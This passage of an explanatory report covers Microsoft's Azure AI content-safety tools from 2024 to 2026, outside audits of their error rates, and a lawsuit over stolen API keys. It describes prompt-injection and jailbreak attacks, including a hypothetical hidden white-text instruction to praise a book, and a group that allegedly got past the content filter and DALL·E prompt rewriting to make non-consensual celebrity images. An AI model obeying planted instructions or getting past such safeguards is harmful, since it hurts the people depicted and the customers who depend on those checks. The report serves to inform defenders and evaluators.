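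The Code is less strict with customers who use Content Safety to moderate other people's posts. A forum has to send threats and slurs to the service to have them scored, and Microsoft doesn't treat this alone as a violation. But Microsoft forbids customers to use the service to build a collection of harmful content, except for limited purposes such as testing and improving their own safety systems. It also reserves the right to add to its content rules and to limit what its services will discuss, even on topics the Code allows.

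## 2024 to 2026: new safeguards, outside tests and Boyd's departure

When Boyd promised customers "tools and dials" in December 2023, those controls mostly covered the four harm categories. The categories don't cover a user who politely persuades a model to break its rules, or a model that invents an inoffensive fact. On 28 March 2024 Microsoft announced tools for both problems, along with a dashboard that shows customers what their filters block. Sarah Bird explained the new defenses to the press.

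### Prompt Shields and groundedness detection

Prompt Shields checks for two kinds of malicious instruction. In a direct attack, or jailbreak, the user types the instruction. In an indirect attack, someone hides it in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. If the publisher's assistant also summarized manuscripts from strangers, an author could add an instruction in white type to praise the book. The four harm classifiers would rate that line as safe because it contains nothing violent or hateful.

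In *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*, Davalos (2024) described indirect attacks as instructions planted in a model's training data. That is misleading, because Prompt Shields inspects text before it reaches a trained model and can do nothing about the training data.

According to Davalos, signs of an attack include repeating a question and asking the model to play a role. An impatient user may also repeat a question, and a novelist may ask for role-play, so some false positives seem unavoidable. Bird also said customers couldn't rely on the model alone, because jailbreaks are "an inherent weakness of the model technology". Boyd had counted the model's own training as a layer of protection in March 2023, and Bird's remark explains why Microsoft put other layers around it.

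Groundedness detection compares an answer with source text that the application supplies, and flags statements the source doesn't support. A polite chapter summary that names the wrong murderer would pass the harm classifiers, but this check could catch the error by comparing the summary with the chapter. It is much less useful when a student asks a chatbot about cell division with no textbook attached. It also can't catch errors the model copies from an inaccurate source.

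Three months earlier, when VentureBeat asked Boyd about made-up answers, he had talked about training methods, better prompts and users correcting mistakes. Microsoft now also offered a tool to detect such answers.

### Monitoring for customers

Qiyang (2024), writing for Microsoft in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, explained that the dashboard shows customers how many requests in their real traffic the filter blocked, what share of the total that was, and how the blocks vary by category, by severity and over time.

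None of these figures is an error rate. If blocks for violence double in a week, an employee may be misusing the system, or the publisher may have just bought a list of thrillers. Someone has to read the blocked prompts to find out which.

The same tool produces the reports on abusive users. Microsoft combines the results of small classifiers and language models into a weighted score for each user. It then lists as "potentially abusive" either everyone above a set score or the users with the highest scores. The second method is odd because it lists users even when all of them behave well. The customer decides what to do about the listed users, and would be wise to look at their prompts before suspending anyone.

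### Foundry Safety and AI agents

Agents raise a problem that a chat filter wasn't built for. An agent that issues refunds can do harm by paying the wrong person, without writing an offensive word. On 18 November 2026 Microsoft grouped its tools for this under the name Foundry Safety, in a post by an employee with the username mesameki, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*

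Developers choose the controls, called Guardrails, and Foundry applies them while the agent runs. The underlying engine, called "agent controls", combines fixed rules, classifiers and judgments by a language model. For the refund agent, a fixed rule might cap payments at $500, a classifier might detect a threat from a customer, and a language model might judge whether a reply promises something the company doesn't offer. Microsoft says the engine also works with other companies' clouds and agent software.

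Two further tools test the controls. Safety Rubric Evaluators measure an agent's behavior against a written specification before and after release. The AI Red Teaming Agent attacks the agent to find failures before a real attacker does.

A new compliance view then shows administrators which agents break company policy. A policy can restrict which models and tools agents use and which outside addresses they contact, or require protections such as jailbreak detection. This could help the game studio whose developer gave an agent a looser filter than the one on its model, because the studio could now set a company-wide requirement and look for agents that violate it.

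An agent can comply with such a policy and still let harmful text through, because a filter that is switched on may not work well. The customer also has to write the rules and specifications, which takes much more work than picking one of three thresholds.

### What the filters miss

Outside researchers have measured some of the error rates that Microsoft left out of its documentation. The largest of these audits, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), sent about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. The Microsoft service it tested was version 1.0 of Azure Content Moderator, an older product than Azure AI Content Safety.

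The Microsoft service did badly on both datasets. It missed 64 percent of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a set of mostly implicit hate speech written by AI, while Amazon's service missed 52 percent. On HateXplain, a set of short, explicit posts, it wrongly flagged 61 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 44 percent for Amazon's. Hartmann and colleagues also measured how well each service separated hateful from harmless text about eight groups. For ToxiGen text about LGBTQIA+ people, the Microsoft service scored 49 percent, and random guessing would score 50. These results are a good reason to test any Microsoft moderation tool on text about minorities, but they can't be taken as error rates for Content Safety.

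*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Content Safety with Prompt Shields switched on. The team, from the AI testing company Giskard, collected 68 documented conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay denied the Holocaust in 2016. The team then wrote a corrected version of each and ran both sets through a range of tools.

| Tool | Bad conversations caught (of 68) | Corrected ones flagged (of 68) |
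|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety with Prompt Shields | 33 | 1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective (Google) | 7 | 0 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, instructed as a moderator | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instructed as a moderator | 60 | 3 |

Azure's result is respectable, but it missed more than half of the failures. Four of the other dedicated moderation tools caught more, though three of them also flagged between a quarter and about half of the corrected conversations. The exception was LangchainEval, which relies on a commercial language model. Misinformation was the most common problem among the incidents the team reviewed, and Azure's four harm classifiers can't detect it. GPT-4o and Claude did far better, partly because they received a list of the hazards and read whole conversations,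 while the team had to check messages one at a time with Azure. Both models also cost more and take longer. Given these results, Microsoft's decision to add language-model judgments to its agent controls looks sensible.

The single false alarm makes Azure look slightly better than it should, because the team checked only the chatbot's messages in the corrected conversations, while Azure's built-in filter also checks what users type. The sample is also small, and 33 out of 68 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 37 to 60 percent. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating the collection as a quantitative benchmark.

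Prompt Shields did no better when tested on its own. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) found that it caught 36 percent of malicious prompts and wrongly flagged about 7 percent of harmless ones. When the testers put the application's standing instructions before each prompt, it caught 48 percent, with almost no increase in false positives. Rebuff, a rival tool, scored higher on accuracy but wrongly flagged 68 percent of harmless prompts and took 29 seconds per prompt, which would be too slow for a chat.

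### Results by language

In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) show how much accuracy can drop outside the eight languages Microsoft tested. They took 600 prompts (349 harmful and 251 harmless) from three English safety datasets, had people correct machine translations into seven Southeast Asian languages, and ran every version through Content Safety.

They reported F1, a score out of 100 that combines how much harm a tool catches with how often its flags are right. Content Safety scored 57.5 in English and 37.6 on average across the eight languages. Together with the false positive rates, these scores are enough to work out the actual counts:

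| Language | Harmful prompts caught (of 349) | Share missed | Harmless prompts flagged (of 251) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 148 | 58% | 18 |
| Indonesian | 108 | 69% | 13 |
| Tamil | 95 | 73% | 15 |
| Vietnamese | 82 | 77% | 16 |
| Thai | 80 | 77% | 14 |
| Malay | 79 | 77% | 18 |
| Tagalog | 55 | 84% | 8 |
| Burmese | 43 | 88% | 14 |

Of these languages, only English is on Microsoft's list of eight. A company that opened a support chat in Myanmar would get severity scores for Burmese text, as it does for English, but could not tell from them that the classifier misses most of what it should catch.

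Some of the English misses occur because safety datasets like these include requests about fraud, hacking and other crimes, which don't belong to any of Microsoft's four categories. That can't explain the gap between English and Burmese, though, because the prompts are the same in both languages.

Content Safety had the lowest average F1 of the four commercial services. OpenAI Moderation scored 42.6, Google Model Armor 50.8 and Lakera 72.3. Google and Lakera also flagged more harmless prompts, at 16.7 and 10.9 percent against Azure's 5.8. When Tasawong and colleagues used a measure that covers every possible threshold, Azure scored slightly higher than Google and Lakera on these translated prompts. Azure's threshold therefore probably explains part of its low F1, and a customer could catch more harmful prompts by also blocking low-severity content, though this would produce more false positives.

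The same team also collected requests for content that breaks local norms, such as articles encouraging people to do things that are taboo in their country. All the tools did much worse on these, even in English. Adjusting a threshold can't fix that, because the classifier has to be able to recognize the taboo.

Azure did better in a test from Singapore. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,341 texts in Singlish, the local variety of English, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Content Safety averaged an F1 of 66.2, compared with 51.1 for OpenAI Moderation, 69.5 for Google Model Armor and 82.3 for the open model Qwen3Guard, which scored highest.

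The ranking may be misleading for two reasons. The team generated about a fifth of the texts by attacking five moderation tools, including Azure's but not Qwen3Guard, and keeping the ones that fooled them. Also, because 77 percent of the texts are unsafe, a program that flagged every text would get an F1 score of about 87 by the usual formula, higher than any system's average. A customer who chose a filter from this F1 table could end up with one that blocks far too much.

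Chua and colleagues give the example of Singlish speakers who say they'll "jump down MRT track", meaning in front of a train, when they are only frustrated. Most of the tools treated the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm, but the team doesn't say whether Azure's was one of them.

All these tests examined moderation tools by themselves. On Azure OpenAI the model may also refuse a harmful request that the filter misses, so fewer harmful answers should reach users than the miss rates suggest.

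### Why developers still complain about wrong blocks

Developers on Microsoft's forum, such as Bell and nonplasmic, mostly complain that harmless text is flagged. But Content Safety rarely flagged harmless text in the tests that used it.

Both can be true, because some customers get more false positives than others. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests across all its customers. A travel agency may never see a wrong block, while a company that transcribes police interviews sees them every day. The low average doesn't help the second company, particularly if it is too small to get Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off. We can't tell from forum posts how many companies are in that position, since satisfied customers have no reason to post.

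### Stolen keys and abuse monitoring

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to Azure, to generate illicit content. The thieves had found the keys on public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia that December, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on.

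In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network in which some members wrote the tools, others adapted and sold them, and users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer people to the police in the United States and abroad.

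Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group made "thousands of harmful images" with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. These are only Microsoft's claims, but they are unflattering to Microsoft. The complaint lists the protections that the group allegedly got past, including the content filter and a default Azure feature that rewrites every DALL·E prompt to make it safer, especially in how it depicts public figures.

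Abuse monitoring scores a customer's Azure resource, so a thief's prompts count against the company whose key was stolen. Monitoring can detect a problem with the account, but someone then has to work out that the customer is a victim. In its announcement, Microsoft doesn't explain what first alerted it or when the misuse began, so the case doesn't show whether monitoring detected the misuse or how quickly.

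The case does show a duty that only customers can carry out, since Microsoft can't keep a key secret once a developer has pasted it into public code. Microsoft's customer agreement, which the complaint quotes, makes customers responsible for controlling access to the service and for any use that breaks the agreement. Microsoft could hardly have recovered much by enforcing that clause against the victims, and instead sued the alleged thieves under laws on computer fraud, copyright protection, trademarks and racketeering.

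### Boyd's last interviews and his move to Anthropic

Late in his time at Microsoft, Boyd discussed the AI platform with the analyst Anurag Rana on Tech Disruptors, a Bloomberg Intelligence podcast. The episode's published summary covers securing company data, finding the right information for a model, comparing prompts across models, and controlling costs by sending each request to a suitable model. It doesn't mention content filters or abuse monitoring, and securing company data is the closest it comes to safety. The topics it covers matter to customers trying to move from a pilot to wide use, and Boyd's job was to sell to those customers.

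Boyd announced on 7 April 2026 that he had joined Anthropic as head of infrastructure, a week after GeekWire reported that he had left Microsoft. Rahul Patil, Anthropic's chief technology officer, said Boyd would build and scale the systems the company needs for research and product development, CRN reported. Anthropic needed the capacity because its annualized revenue had just passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

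In his announcement, Boyd praised Anthropic's models and its commitment to its mission, and wrote that it would be important to bring powerful AI to the world "in a way that brings the benefits to everyone". He had raised the same concern on the MIT podcast three years earlier. He no longer spoke for Microsoft's safety tools, and mesameki explained Foundry Safety when the company introduced it that November.
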